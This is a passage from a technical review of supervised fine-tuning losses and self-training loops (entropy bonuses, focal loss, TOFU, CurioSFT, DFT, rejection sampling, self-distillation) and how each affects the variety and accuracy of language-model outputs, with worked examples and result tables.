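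*SED-SFT*, which introduces a competing loss, tested the idea on mathematics. It fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on 20,000 examples, then applied the same reinforcement learning with GRPO. The table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks.

| Loss used in SFT | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: after SFT | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: after reinforcement learning | Llama-3.2-3B: after SFT | Llama-3.2-3B: after reinforcement learning |
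|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.3% | 56.0% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| GEM | 40.9% | 55.5% | 20.6% | 32.7% |

GEM increased variety. On competition problems, the Llama model's Self-BLEU, which is lower when outputs are more varied, was 38.5 with GEM and 43.1 with cross-entropy. But after reinforcement learning, neither model was more accurate starting from GEM than from cross-entropy. The Qwen model improved by 14.6 points from its GEM checkpoint and 12.7 from its cross-entropy one. This is consistent with the extra variety helping, but the larger improvement only made up for lower starting accuracy. The Llama model improved less from its GEM checkpoint and finished 3 points lower than it did from its cross-entropy one.

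*SED-SFT* attributes this to GEM encouraging variety at every token. Alternatives are useful where a solution could take several routes, but not in the middle of a multiplication. This explanation may be only partly right, because GEM's updates are close to zero wherever the model is already confident of the correct token. That gives less protection at steps where only one token is right but the model is still unsure, and such steps are probably common for a 3-billion-parameter model.

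The experiment has limits as a test of GEM. Both models were already instruction-tuned, so their output distributions may have been narrow before training with either loss. The researchers also selected the 2,069 problems for reinforcement learning by how often the Qwen model solved them, so the difficulty may not have suited the Llama model. The differences for Qwen are small and inconsistent, with GEM ahead on four of the eight benchmarks after reinforcement learning, but GEM was behind on seven for Llama.

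Klypa and Cherednichenko say it is an open question how diversity-preserving losses affect later reinforcement learning. GEM's result does not answer it for other methods. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a different way of keeping entropy during SFT raised accuracy after reinforcement learning from 53.7% to 58.7%.

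## Other loss functions: entropy bonuses, focal weighting and self-distilled targets

GEM preserves variety by changing how cross-entropy moves probability between tokens. A more obvious fix is to keep cross-entropy and add a bonus for entropy, so that the loss at each position becomes

L = −ln pᵢ − c H(p),

where pᵢ is the probability of the reference token, H(p) is the entropy of the model's distribution and c sets the size of the bonus. This works badly because entropy also rises when nonsense becomes more likely.

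### Why an entropy bonus lifts nonsense

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on UltraFeedback with an entropy bonus of c = 0.1, the best of the three values they tried. In a sample about Atlantis, fragments of code and other languages interrupted otherwise fluent sentences. Li and colleagues argue that the bonus dominates for very unlikely tokens, because the derivative of entropy with respect to a token's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Klypa and Cherednichenko object that training works through log-probabilities and logits, and that the derivative of entropy with respect to a logit shrinks to zero.

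Both calculations are correct, but what matters is how the bonus compares with cross-entropy on the same token. For any token j other than the reference, a step of size η changes the logit by

η pⱼ [c(−ln pⱼ − H) − 1].

The −1 comes from cross-entropy and the rest from the bonus. Both effects shrink as pⱼ falls, but the bonus shrinks more slowly, so it outweighs cross-entropy when −ln pⱼ exceeds H + 1/c. If c is 0.1 and H is 0.5 nats, this happens below a probability of about 0.003%. A nonsense token with a probability of one in a million therefore rises, while "tea", a good alternative at 1%, still falls.

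If training on a single reference answer with an entropy bonus of weight c ran to convergence, all tokens other than the reference token would be equally likely, so a sensible alternative such as "tea" would have the same probability as a stray bracket. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, their combined probability would be about 0.7% at c = 0.06, 10% at c = 0.08 and 23% at c = 0.1. Real runs stop well before convergence, but this sensitivity to c shows why the bonus is hard to tune.

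*Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar threshold when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions. An entropy bonus of 0.06 did not reliably improve results, and at 0.08 or above, entropy could explode and destabilise training. The extra entropy did not improve pass@32 either. Applying the bonus only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy worked better. Average accuracy on three tests outside mathematics was 52.3%, compared with 51.3% without a bonus and 50.4% with a bonus on every token.

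*SED-SFT* also penalises only uncertain positions, where the model's two or three most likely tokens hold less than a set share of the probability. At these positions it adds (pᵢ − ½)² to cross-entropy, where pᵢ is the reference token's probability. When pᵢ is 90%, this reduces the size of the gradient on that token's logit from 0.10 to 0.028. The paper's main experiments leave 70% of positions unpenalised. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Self-BLEU on competition problems fell from 43.1 to 35.6, and accuracy after reinforcement learning rose from 35.7% to 37.7%. The accuracy gain disappeared when 50% or 80% of positions were left unpenalised.

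### Focal loss and λ-PR

Focal loss comes from computer vision, where it stops common, easy examples from dominating training. It multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the reference becomes more likely:

L = −(1 − pᵢ)^γ ln pᵢ.

For a single reference, this multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by

g(pᵢ) = (1 − pᵢ)^γ − γ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(γ−1) ln pᵢ.

With γ = 3, the value Klypa and Cherednichenko use, g is about 1.3 when the reference has a probability of 10%, 0.38 at 50% and 0.004 at 90%. Training therefore concentrates on tokens the model has not yet learned, including rare patterns in the data. In the earlier four-token example, ten steps of focal loss raise the reference's probability from 20% to 71% and leave 1.32 bits of entropy, compared with 92% and 0.52 bits for cross-entropy. Direct Coverage Optimization similarly weakens training on a whole answer as its probability rises.

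λ-PR, which Klypa and Cherednichenko take from a 2025 paper by Verine and colleagues, uses a hard cut-off. Leaving aside a factor for the token's position, its loss is −w ln pᵢ, with

w = pᵢ / [α + (1 − α)pᵢ] if pᵢ is at or below δ, and w = 0 otherwise.

The cut-off δ depends on α, the answer's length and λ, the setting that trades quality against diversity. If α is 0.1 and δ is 50%, a reference token to which the model assigns 40% probability gets 87% of the usual update, one at 1% gets 9%, and one at 60% gets none. The low weight on unlikely tokens is meant to protect quality, and the cut-off is meant to protect variety. But many positions have only one acceptable token, such as the second half of a word, and a low cut-off ends the updates there before the model becomes confident.

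### TOFU

Tempered Focal loss (TOFU), which Klypa and Cherednichenko propose, combines focal weighting with GEM's temperature-scaled cross-entropy:

L = −g(pᵢ) β ln qᵢ,

where q is the model's distribution sharpened to temperature β, and training treats g(pᵢ) as a constant. They calculate g from p rather than q because sharpening makes small probabilities smaller still, which would put too much weight on the hardest tokens. With γ = 3 and β = 0.8, ten steps in the four-token example raise the reference to 69% and leave 1.37 bits.

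These losses have a drawback when a context has several references. The table shows the case where the model chooses between two tokens and training continues until the probabilities settle. Its last row is dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), a loss that gives less weight to unlikely tokens.

| Loss | Model's probability for A when 90% of references give A | Model's error rate when 1% of references contain a wrong digit |
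|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90% | 1% |
| GEM, β = 0.7 | 82% | 4% |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 65% | 22% |
| TOFU, γ = 3 and β = 0.8 | 64% | 23% |
| Dynamic fine-tuning | 100% | 0% |

Focal loss and TOFU flatten the data far more than GEM does because they make large updates on rare references and small updates on common ones. This helps with stories but not with arithmetic. Real models can often infer the right digit from context, and they train for less time, so they should make errors less often than the table shows.

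### The losses compared

Klypa and Cherednichenko compared cross-entropy with focal loss, GEM, TOFU and λ-PR in their Alpaca experiment. The table shows the results for OLMo-2-13B. Lower Self-BLEU means more variety. Quality is an AI judge's score out of 5, and the last column is the number of distinct answers out of ten on NoveltyBench.

| Loss | Stories: Self-BLEU | Stories: quality | Short prompts: Self-BLEU | Short prompts: quality | Distinct answers |
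|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Focal loss | 15.9 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| λ-PR | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 9.4 |

λ-PR gave by far the most variety, but its text was unusable. The judge rated it below the untuned base model, which scored 3.7 on stories and 3.8 on short prompts. Among the usable losses, TOFU gave the most varied wording for all six models on both tests.

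TOFU's advantage over GEM is less certain than that record suggests. Klypa and Cherednichenko chose TOFU's settings partly by testing on NoveltyBench, but kept GEM's from its original paper. A lower β might have made GEM equally varied. On NoveltyBench's utility score, GEM scored higher than TOFU for four of the six models and lower for one, although the differences were small compared with the variation between prompts.

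Some of the new variety may also have little value. When asked repeatedly for a funny joke, the TOFU version of Mistral-12B repeated itself much less than the cross-entropy version, but some of its jokes made no sense. In one, firefighters fight "because they have nine lives".

#### Mathematics, knowledge and safety

In mathematics, TOFU had the highest pass@16 in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, beating cross-entropy by 1.2 to 7.7 points, but its average success rate was lower than cross-entropy's in eight of them. The trade-off was largest for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on grade-school problems, where pass@16 rose from 81.7% to 88.0% and average success fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. TOFU therefore suits a user who can check many answers, but not one who needs a single answer. The researchers sampled TOFU and GEM at temperature 0.3 and cross-entropy at 1, so comparing TOFU with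 GEM is fairer than comparing it with cross-entropy.

Focal loss and TOFU both kept average accuracy on ARC and MMLU, two multiple-choice tests of knowledge, within 0.3 points of cross-entropy, while λ-PR lost about 7 and 8 points. The models always gave their most likely answer on these tests, so the results show that focal loss and TOFU preserved knowledge, but not how often a flatter distribution would produce a wrong fact at temperature 1.

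TOFU affected safety less than GEM did. On the 100 malicious instructions, TOFU raised the share of unsafe replies by 2 to 3 points for Qwen-3-8B and Phi-4-14B, while GEM raised it by 7 to 8 points. On the second set of harmful requests, TOFU lowered that share for Qwen and raised it for Phi.

### CurioSFT: softened predictions as targets

CurioSFT, proposed by Wang, Gu and colleagues, takes its alternative tokens from the model itself. The teacher is a copy of the model that slowly tracks its changes. At each position, the method raises the temperature of the teacher's distribution, then adds a loss that grows with the squared difference between the two models' log-probabilities. Raising the temperature keeps tokens in the same order, so "tea" stays more likely than a stray bracket. Wang, Gu and colleagues prove that, of all distributions with the same higher entropy, the one produced by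 raising the temperature is closest to the original.

The method adds most entropy where the teacher is already uncertain. If the teacher's entropy at a position is H, the target increase in nats is

Δ = 0.5 × sigmoid[2(H − 1.2)],

where the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A search then finds the temperature that produces this increase, within limits of 1.1 and 1.5. At an entropy of 2 nats, the target increase is 0.42. For a digit that the teacher gets right with 99% probability, it is only 0.05, but even that raises the chance of a wrong digit from 1% to about 2%. A fixed temperature of 1.3 would raise it to about 3%. In the experiments, using that fixed temperature lowered accuracy from 51.0% to 49.8% on mathematics and from 54.2% to 52.2% on other subjects.

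Wang, Gu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three epochs on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 46,000 problems, then applied reinforcement learning. The methods they compared include proximal SFT, which limits how far each update can move the model.

| Loss used in SFT | Entropy after SFT (nats) | Mathematics after SFT | Mathematics after reinforcement learning | Other subjects after reinforcement learning |
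|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.31 | 48.5% | 53.7% | 59.3% |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3% | 56.2% | 59.4% |
| Dynamic fine-tuning | 0.29 | 48.4% | 54.4% | 59.8% |
| Proximal SFT | 0.32 | 50.3% | 56.8% | 61.1% |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0% | 58.7% | 61.7% |

CurioSFT scored 2.5 points higher than cross-entropy on mathematics after SFT and 5.0 points higher after reinforcement learning. On two other models, the gap after reinforcement learning was 2.3 points (Qwen3-4B-Base) and 2.0 points (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct).

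Wang, Gu and colleagues credit the preserved entropy, but their table only partly supports this. GEM kept the most entropy but finished third, behind Proximal SFT, which finished second with barely more entropy than cross-entropy training left. Staying close to the starting model may matter as much as entropy does. Cross-entropy training also raised the model's entropy, from 0.15 nats before SFT to 0.31 after, so this experiment does not show a method reversing a loss of entropy relative to the base model.

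GEM's 2.5-point gain after reinforcement learning also conflicts with *SED-SFT*, where GEM did not help, possibly because that experiment started from instruction-tuned models.

### Losses that sharpen further

Some newer losses do the opposite of focal loss and give less weight to unlikely tokens. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, proposed the best known of them, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT). It multiplies the cross-entropy loss for each token by the token's current probability, which training treats as a constant:

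L = −pᵢ ln pᵢ.

A reference token with a probability of 1% therefore gets a hundredth of the usual update. This is meant to stop unlikely reference tokens from causing large, disruptive changes to the model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 15.9% before fine-tuning, 18.0% after ordinary SFT and 31.6% after DFT.

The same weighting removes minority answers even when the data contain them. DFT's gradient is the gradient of −pᵢ, so training maximises the average probability of the references, which is highest when the model always gives the most common one. If 70% of references say "apple" and 30% say "banana", cross-entropy settles at 70% and 30%, but DFT keeps shifting probability to "apple" until it reaches 100%. This also filters out rare mistakes, which may be part of why DFT works in mathematics.

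Wu and colleagues found that DFT pushed token probabilities in the training set towards both extremes. The tokens pushed towards zero were mostly punctuation and common words such as "the". They also report that ordinary SFT raised accuracy on factual questions from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. DFT gives the most weight to tokens the model already assigns high probability, which makes it harder for the model to learn new facts.

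In *SED-SFT*, repeated samples from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were less varied after DFT than after cross-entropy, with a Self-BLEU of 51.3 compared with 43.1. The DFT version was initially more accurate (25.4% compared with 22.3%), but less accurate after both versions had been through reinforcement learning (31.0% compared with 35.7%). In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) found that many tokens had near-zero entropy after DFT. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks.

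| Training | Average accuracy | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 64.1% |
| Cross-entropy | 23.5% | 55.5% |
| DFT | 35.9% | 53.9% |
| DFT with weights from the untuned model | 39.7% | 68.6% |

DFT raised average accuracy by 15 points, but the model solved fewer problems within sixteen attempts (pass@16) than it had before training. Pass@16 also fell on Qwen3-8B-Base, though slightly less than with cross-entropy.

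The last row is PriFT's simplest version. It takes each token's weight from a frozen copy of the model before SFT, so the weight does not grow as the token becomes more likely during training. In the fruit example, if the untuned model gave "apple" 60% and "banana" 40%, training would settle at 78% and 22%. That is still narrower than the data, but the model would still sometimes answer "banana". Wang, Salzmann and colleagues trained for one epoch, so the gain does not show what longer training would do on prompts with one reference.

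### Choosing a loss

The evidence is strongest for TOFU and GEM on open-ended text, and for CurioSFT on mathematics before reinforcement learning. None of these studies compared its method with a model trained on cross-entropy and sampled at a range of higher temperatures. A developer should try that first because it takes less compute.

| Method | What it needs | What it protects | Where it fails |
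|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | One extra term and a carefully tuned weight | Entropy of any kind | Makes nonsense more likely |
| SED-SFT | A threshold estimated from sample data | Alternatives at uncertain tokens | The gain depends on the share of tokens it penalises |
| Focal loss | A changed loss and one setting | Rare patterns in the data | Can copy rare mistakes too often |
| λ-PR | A changed loss and two settings | Variety, including noise | Unusable text and lost knowledge |
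| GEM | Logits divided by β during training | Tokens that are already unlikely | Mathematics at temperature 1; more unsafe replies |
| TOFU | A changed loss and two settings | Varied text and pass@k | Accuracy on the first attempt |
| CurioSFT | A second copy of the model and about 25% more time per step | Alternatives that the model already considers likely | Knowledge the model lacks; untested on stories |
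| DFT | One changed line of code | Accuracy on the first attempt | Minority answers and new facts |
| PriFT | One extra pass over the data with the untuned model | The untuned model's range of solutions | Answers that the untuned model considers unlikely |

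## Training on the model's own outputs: rejection sampling and self-distillation

Developers can also fine-tune a model on its own answers. This costs less than paying people or using a stronger teacher model to write them, and a program can check the answers in mathematics and code. Over repeated rounds, small losses of variety can compound, because the model trained in one round writes the training data for the next.

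### The rejection-sampling loop

The basic method repeats five steps.

1. The current model writes k answers to every training prompt.
2. A program checks each answer, usually by comparing its final result with a known one or by running tests. A reward model can add a score.
3. The developer keeps the answers that pass and discards the rest.
4. The developer fine-tunes a model on the kept answers with ordinary cross-entropy loss.
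5. The new model writes the next round's answers.

In step 4, some developers start again from the original model each time, while others continue from the latest one.

The early versions were STaR (2022), rejection-sampling fine-tuning (2023) and ReST (2023). Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STaR*, report that such loops usually stop improving after three to five rounds. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, tested three models on four benchmarks. Accuracy rose, for example from 41.6% to 53.9% for Llama 2 7B on grade-school mathematics, but the gains levelled off or slightly reversed after four or five rounds. As first-attempt accuracy rose, the models' answers became less varied and their performance on unfamiliar problems fell.

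The loop can reduce variety both by dropping hard prompts from the training data and by making the kept answers to a single prompt more alike.

### How hard prompts drop out

Suppose the model writes four answers to each prompt. A prompt that it solves 90% of the time yields 3.6 kept answers on average, and one that it solves 5% of the time yields 0.2. The two prompts started with equal weight, but the easy one now supplies 18 times as much training data. The hard prompt also has an 81% chance of yielding no correct answers, and so no training data, in that round.

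Keeping at most one answer per prompt would reduce the imbalance from 18:1 to about 5:1. It would not recover the prompts with no correct answers, and it would remove any variety among the answers to the easy prompt.

*Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (Ding, Xi and colleagues, 2024) studied this loss in four base models. It took the term "tail narrowing" from earlier work on synthetic data. Compared with the original training set, the models' own correct solutions covered fewer hard problems, were shorter and used more predictable wording.

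Their remedy, guided sampling, gives the model extra attempts with a hint on any problem it solves less than half the time. They tried four kinds of hint: the final answer, the full reference solution, the first steps of that solution, and feedback from a stronger model on a failed attempt. The table shows results for Llama3-8B after four rounds with eight samples per problem. Accuracy is the average over three mathematics tests.

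| Training data | Samples drawn | Problems with a correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original solutions only (SFT) | none | not applicable | 37.3% |
| Basic loop | 240,000 | 68.6% | 36.9% |
| Up to 64 unguided attempts at hard problems | 850,000 | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Up to 128 unguided attempts at hard problems | 1,260,000 | 88.7% | 37.6% |
| Hint: final answer | 310,000 | 98.5% | 38.7% |
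| Hint: full solution | 290,000 | 99.8% | 39.1% |
| Feedback from a stronger model | 310,000 | 97.3% | 39.3% |
| Hint: first steps of the solution | 320,000 | 90.2% | 41.6% |

The basic loop did slightly worse than ordinary SFT. Unguided sampling recovered many of the missing problems, but it used roughly three to four times as many samples as guided sampling and improved accuracy less. Showing the first steps as a hint worked best for three of the four models. With Mistral-7B, the basic loop lowered accuracy from 28.3% to 25.2%, and this hint raised it to 31.2%.

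Covering more problems did not always produce a better model. When shown the full solution, the models produced a correct answer to almost every problem, but they sometimes skipped steps that the solution had supplied, which makes those answers poorer examples of reasoning. Ding and colleagues measured accuracy and coverage, so their study does not show whether guided sampling also preserves different solutions to the same problem.

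Later work by many of the same researchers found the same problem in models that answer questions about images. Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, ran five rounds of self-improvement on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The original data had a balanced range of difficulty, but the easiest of five levels supplied 51% of the models' own correct solutions, and the hardest supplied almost none. Solutions to the hardest problems also shrank by 56.5% over the five rounds, to an average of 136 tokens, and became shorter than solutions to easy problems.

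Drawing more samples helped only at first. A model trained with 16 samples per problem scored 3.9 points higher than one trained with four after one round, but 0.4 points lower after five. The next table shows average accuracy for four ways of rebalancing the data, all after five rounds with 16 samples per problem.

| Change to the loop | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4% | 49.6% |
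| Keep at most four answers per problem | 42.4% | 47.9% |
| Repeat kept answers until every solved problem has 16 | 42.3% | 51.9% |
| Draw extra samples where attempts failed | 42.0% | 49.1% |
| Continue from partway through a correct solution | 43.9% | 50.0% |

Repetition and partial solutions helped both models, while the other two changes each made one model worse. If a hard problem has one correct solution, repeating it 16 times gives the problem its full weight but pushes the model towards that single solution, as extra epochs would, and accuracy may not show this narrowing. Continuing from partway through a correct solution can produce new endings, but only if the model has solved the problem at least once. The hints in the earlier study came from reference solutions, so they could also help with problems the model had never solved.

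### How one correct method crowds out another

Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by method A 40% of the time and by method B 20% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 40%. Filtering only for correctness discards the wrong answers and, on average, keeps A and B in their original ratio of 2 to 1. A model that fitted the kept answers exactly would be right every time and still use B a third of the time.

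The ratio changes if the developer samples below temperature 1. Sampling at temperature T raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. If the choice between A and B depends on a single token, sampling at 0.7 turns 2 to 1 into 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7 to 1. If the model fits those samples exactly and the developer samples it at 0.7 again, the new ratio is also raised to the power 1/0.7.

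| Round | Ratio of A to B | Share of correct answers using B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 to 1 | 33% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 4.1 to 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 7.5 to 1 | 12% |

Both studies of hard prompts used a sampling temperature of 0.7. They also started from the original model each round and trained for only one epoch, so their models would not have fitted the samples exactly and should have drifted more slowly than this.

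Small samples cause drift even at temperature 1. If a model's correct answers use method A twice as often as method B, a sample of four will contain no B about 20% of the time and no A about 1% of the time. The average share of B stays at a third, but a model that fits its samples exactly cannot recover a method that is missing from them. With four correct answers kept per round, the chance that two answers use different methods falls by a quarter each round on average, from 44% at the start to 19% after three rounds. This is close to a worst case, because similar prompts can supply the missing method.

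Keeping only the best answer can narrow outputs much faster. Suppose correct answers use A twice as often as B, the reward model slightly prefers A, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring of four correct answers. The developer then keeps B only when all four answers use it, which happens 1 time in 81, so a single round changes the ratio of A to B from 2 to 1 to 80 to 1. The size of the reward model's preference doesn't matter, provided it is consistent.

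Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on competition mathematics for nine rounds, sampling 32 solutions per problem at temperature 1. They measured variety as the share of distinct equations in the model's correct solutions. This share fell steeply when they checked only the final answer. Temperature cannot explain the fall because it was fixed, but small-sample drift and overconfidence from repeated training both could.

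Adding scores from a process reward model, which rates each step of a solution, prevented the share from falling. Zeng and colleagues kept every solution that scored above a threshold, while the best-of-four example kept only the top one, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. They suggest that checking only the answer favours similar lines of reasoning, while scoring the steps selects good solutions of different kinds.

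B-STaR adjusts the sampling temperature and the score threshold for keeping answers before each round of training. It tries several settings on a small set of problems and chooses the one that keeps enough correct answers without keeping too many wrong ones. For example, keeping only two answers to a problem gives the model little to learn from even if both are correct, while keeping 64 answers of which 16 are correct would make most of the training data wrong. With these adjustments, the chance of solving a problem within 32 attempts kept rising during training.

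### What fresh data and outside checks change

The best-known warning about such loops is the 2024 work on model collapse by Shumailov and colleagues, who studied models retrained on their own generations. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation, summarises the collapse in two stages, in which rare outputs disappear first and the model then converges on a single kind of output with almost no variation. Finite sampling causes this loss. For example, an answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 37% of samples of 100, and a model trained only on such a sample has no example of it to learn from.

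According to the same review, Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that collapse happens only when synthetic data replaces real data. If developers instead add each round's outputs to the real data, the error stays bounded.

In the example with two methods, suppose half of each round's training data are human answers that use A and B in the original 2 to 1 ratio, and the other half come from the model at temperature 0.7. After three rounds, the ratio is about 2.7 to 1, compared with 7.5 to 1 without the human answers, and it eventually settles near 2.9 to 1. Sampling from the model still sharpens the ratio each round, but the human answers move it back toward 2 to 1. This works only if the human data contain both methods, so a dataset with one reference response per prompt may do little to preserve variety in the answers to that prompt.

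Ding and colleagues tested adding a small amount of outside data: a problem's reference solution went into the training set whenever all of the model's attempts at that problem failed. Accuracy was higher than in the basic loop across different models and numbers of samples, and the added solutions reduced the decline that occurred when the models wrote only one or two answers per problem.

An outside check keeps wrong answers from accumulating over rounds of training. The original model-collapse loops had no such check. But it can only choose among the answers the model writes, so it cannot restore a correct method the model has stopped using. A check of only the final answer can also accept faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

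Researchers have proposed other safeguards. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) lists training on wrong answers as negative examples and ordering the problems by difficulty. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) cites several studies in which moving from easy to hard problems over the rounds improved performance. However, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes cases where training on a model's own outputs made them more often correct but less diverse.

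### Self-distillation from a correct example

Rejection sampling treats a whole answer as good or bad, while self-distillation corrects each token. As in on-policy distillation, a teacher grades the student's own answers, but here the teacher is a copy of the same model that is given a correct example along with the prompt. The student is given only the prompt. The example can come from a person, a stronger model or the student's own successful attempts.

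Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, argue that self-distillation can narrow a model's outputs even when every example is correct. Common methods are more likely to appear in the sampled example, and the teacher gives higher probabilities to answers that resemble the example. Rare but correct methods therefore get lower probabilities.

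Their theory assumes a frozen teacher, training that minimises reverse KL, and a KL penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability for answer y, the best student under this objective is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp[I(y) / (1 + β)],

where I(y) is the average over correct examples d of ln[π₀(y | d) / π₀(y)]. This average measures how much more likely the model finds y after seeing an example. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the corresponding formula is

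π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp[R(y) / β],

where R is the reward. Two correct answers get the same reward, so reinforcement learning leaves their ratio unchanged in theory. Self-distillation changes it unless the examples support both answers equally.

In the earlier 2 to 1 model, suppose that seeing an example of either method triples the odds of that method. Two-thirds of the examples use A, so A gets more support. With no penalty, the formula gives a new ratio of 2 × 3^(1/3), or about 2.9 to 1. With β = 1, it gives 2.4 to 1. If each new model becomes the teacher for the next round, two more rounds without the penalty raise the ratio from 2.9 to 4.9 and then to 10.

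#### A hundred actions, two of them good regions

Nicolicioiu and colleagues illustrated the feedback loop with a simulated model that chooses among 100 actions. The actions form four equal blocks, and only those in the first and third earn a reward. The starting model gives some probability to every block and slightly more to one of the rewarded blocks. For self-distillation, they built the teacher from the student's current distribution by raising the probabilities near one of the student's own correct actions.

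The self-distilled student converged on whichever rewarded block was slightly more probable at the start, at every KL penalty strength tested. Reinforcement learning with GRPO kept both blocks whenever the penalty was above zero.

The simulation gives a more pessimistic result than the formula, in which a stronger penalty brings the student closer to its original ratio. One difference is that the simulated teacher changes with the student, so each shift contributes to the next. An extremely strong penalty should still keep a model from shifting, but it would also stop the model from learning much.

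#### Results with language models

The same researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through small graphs whose nodes were named after birds, fruits and other categories. Each graph had several valid routes, each through a different category, and some were shorter and easier than others. The self-distilled model did well on its first attempt, but further attempts solved few additional graphs. Its 64 answers to each graph also covered fewer categories than the GRPO model's. It failed almost completely on a set of graphs with some routes blocked, which a model could solve only if it had learned several kinds of route.

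They also compared the methods on multiple-choice questions in four sciences. The table gives average accuracy. In the last row, training averaged the signals from three teachers, each given a different correct answer.

| Training | Qwen3-8B: pass@1 | Qwen3-8B: pass@16 | Olmo 3 Instruct: pass@1 | Olmo 3 Instruct: pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Self-distillation, one example | 72.7% | 78.7% | 69.1% | 75.5% |
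| Self-distillation, three examples | 73.4% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 75.3% |

Self-distillation scored higher than GRPO on the first attempt and lower within sixteen attempts, although on materials science the self-distilled Olmo models scored higher on both measures. The table doesn't include the models before training, so it shows that self-distillation left less useful variety than GRPO, but not how much either method removed. Robert and Qader describe the Qwen figures as a change from before self-distillation to after it, but the 71.9% and 83.6% are the GRPO model's scores.

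More varied examples may not be enough to keep the student's answers varied. Robert and Qader recommend them, and the formula suggests they should help, since it keeps the ratio unchanged when the examples support both methods equally. But in the graph task, Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained students on several sets of outside examples, some much more varied than others, and the students' answers had little variety in every case. The teacher's own preferences may matter more than the mix of examples, or reverse KL may concentrate the student on one route whatever the mix.

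### Evidence in favour of self-distillation

Self-distillation looks better when compared with ordinary SFT. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, gave the teacher expert demonstrations and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning. The self-distilled model learned the new tasks better than an SFT model and lost less of its earlier ability. Its pass@k was higher than the starting model's and the SFT model's at every k up to 128.

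They conclude that the model gained new skills instead of concentrating on answers it already gave. That conclusion is reasonable for these tasks, but pass@k does not measure whether the correct answers became more alike. The result is also compatible with the graph and science experiments, because self-distillation may leave more useful variety than SFT but less than reinforcement learning. The studies also used different examples and losses. Shenfeld and colleagues used expert demonstrations and found that forward KL worked best in practice.

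Self-distillation may limit forgetting because its targets stay closer to the original model. On the tool-use task, the teacher's distribution was 0.68 nats from the starting model, compared with 1.26 nats for the SFT model. When the demonstrations contained only short medical answers, SFT cut Olmo 3 Think's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened the average response only to 4,180 tokens. But it took about four times as long as SFT, and a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with it, apparently because the model could not make good use of the demonstrations.

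Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, compared self-distillation with SFT using the same solutions from a stronger model. On questions about images, self-distillation raised average accuracy by 3.7 points and SFT by 2.1. On problems that only the stronger model had solved, the gains were 11.8 and 5.3 points. Neither method changed accuracy much on problems that both models could already solve. Incorrect solutions helped the self-distilled model almost as much as correct ones, but using its own correct solutions raised accuracy by only about 1 point. Most of the benefit therefore came from outside information. The study measured only accuracy, so the model's outputs may also have become less varied.

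The teacher's prompt affects how much the student narrows. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems and reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. In shorter runs, they varied the teacher's prompt. When it included error messages and one of the student's earlier correct programs, the student reached 48.3% accuracy and an entropy of 0.38. When it also included the attempt the teacher was grading, accuracy fell to 44.5% and entropy to 0.23. The teacher's own programs then produced the same result as the student's attempt 30% of the time, up from 10%, so the teacher was less likely to try something different.

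A teacher with access to the answer can also make the student explore less. Robert and Qader describe work by Kaur and colleagues in which self-distillation lowered reasoning models' accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms. The teacher with the answer gave less probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often come before a change of approach, and the student learned to use them less.

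### What to log and when to stop

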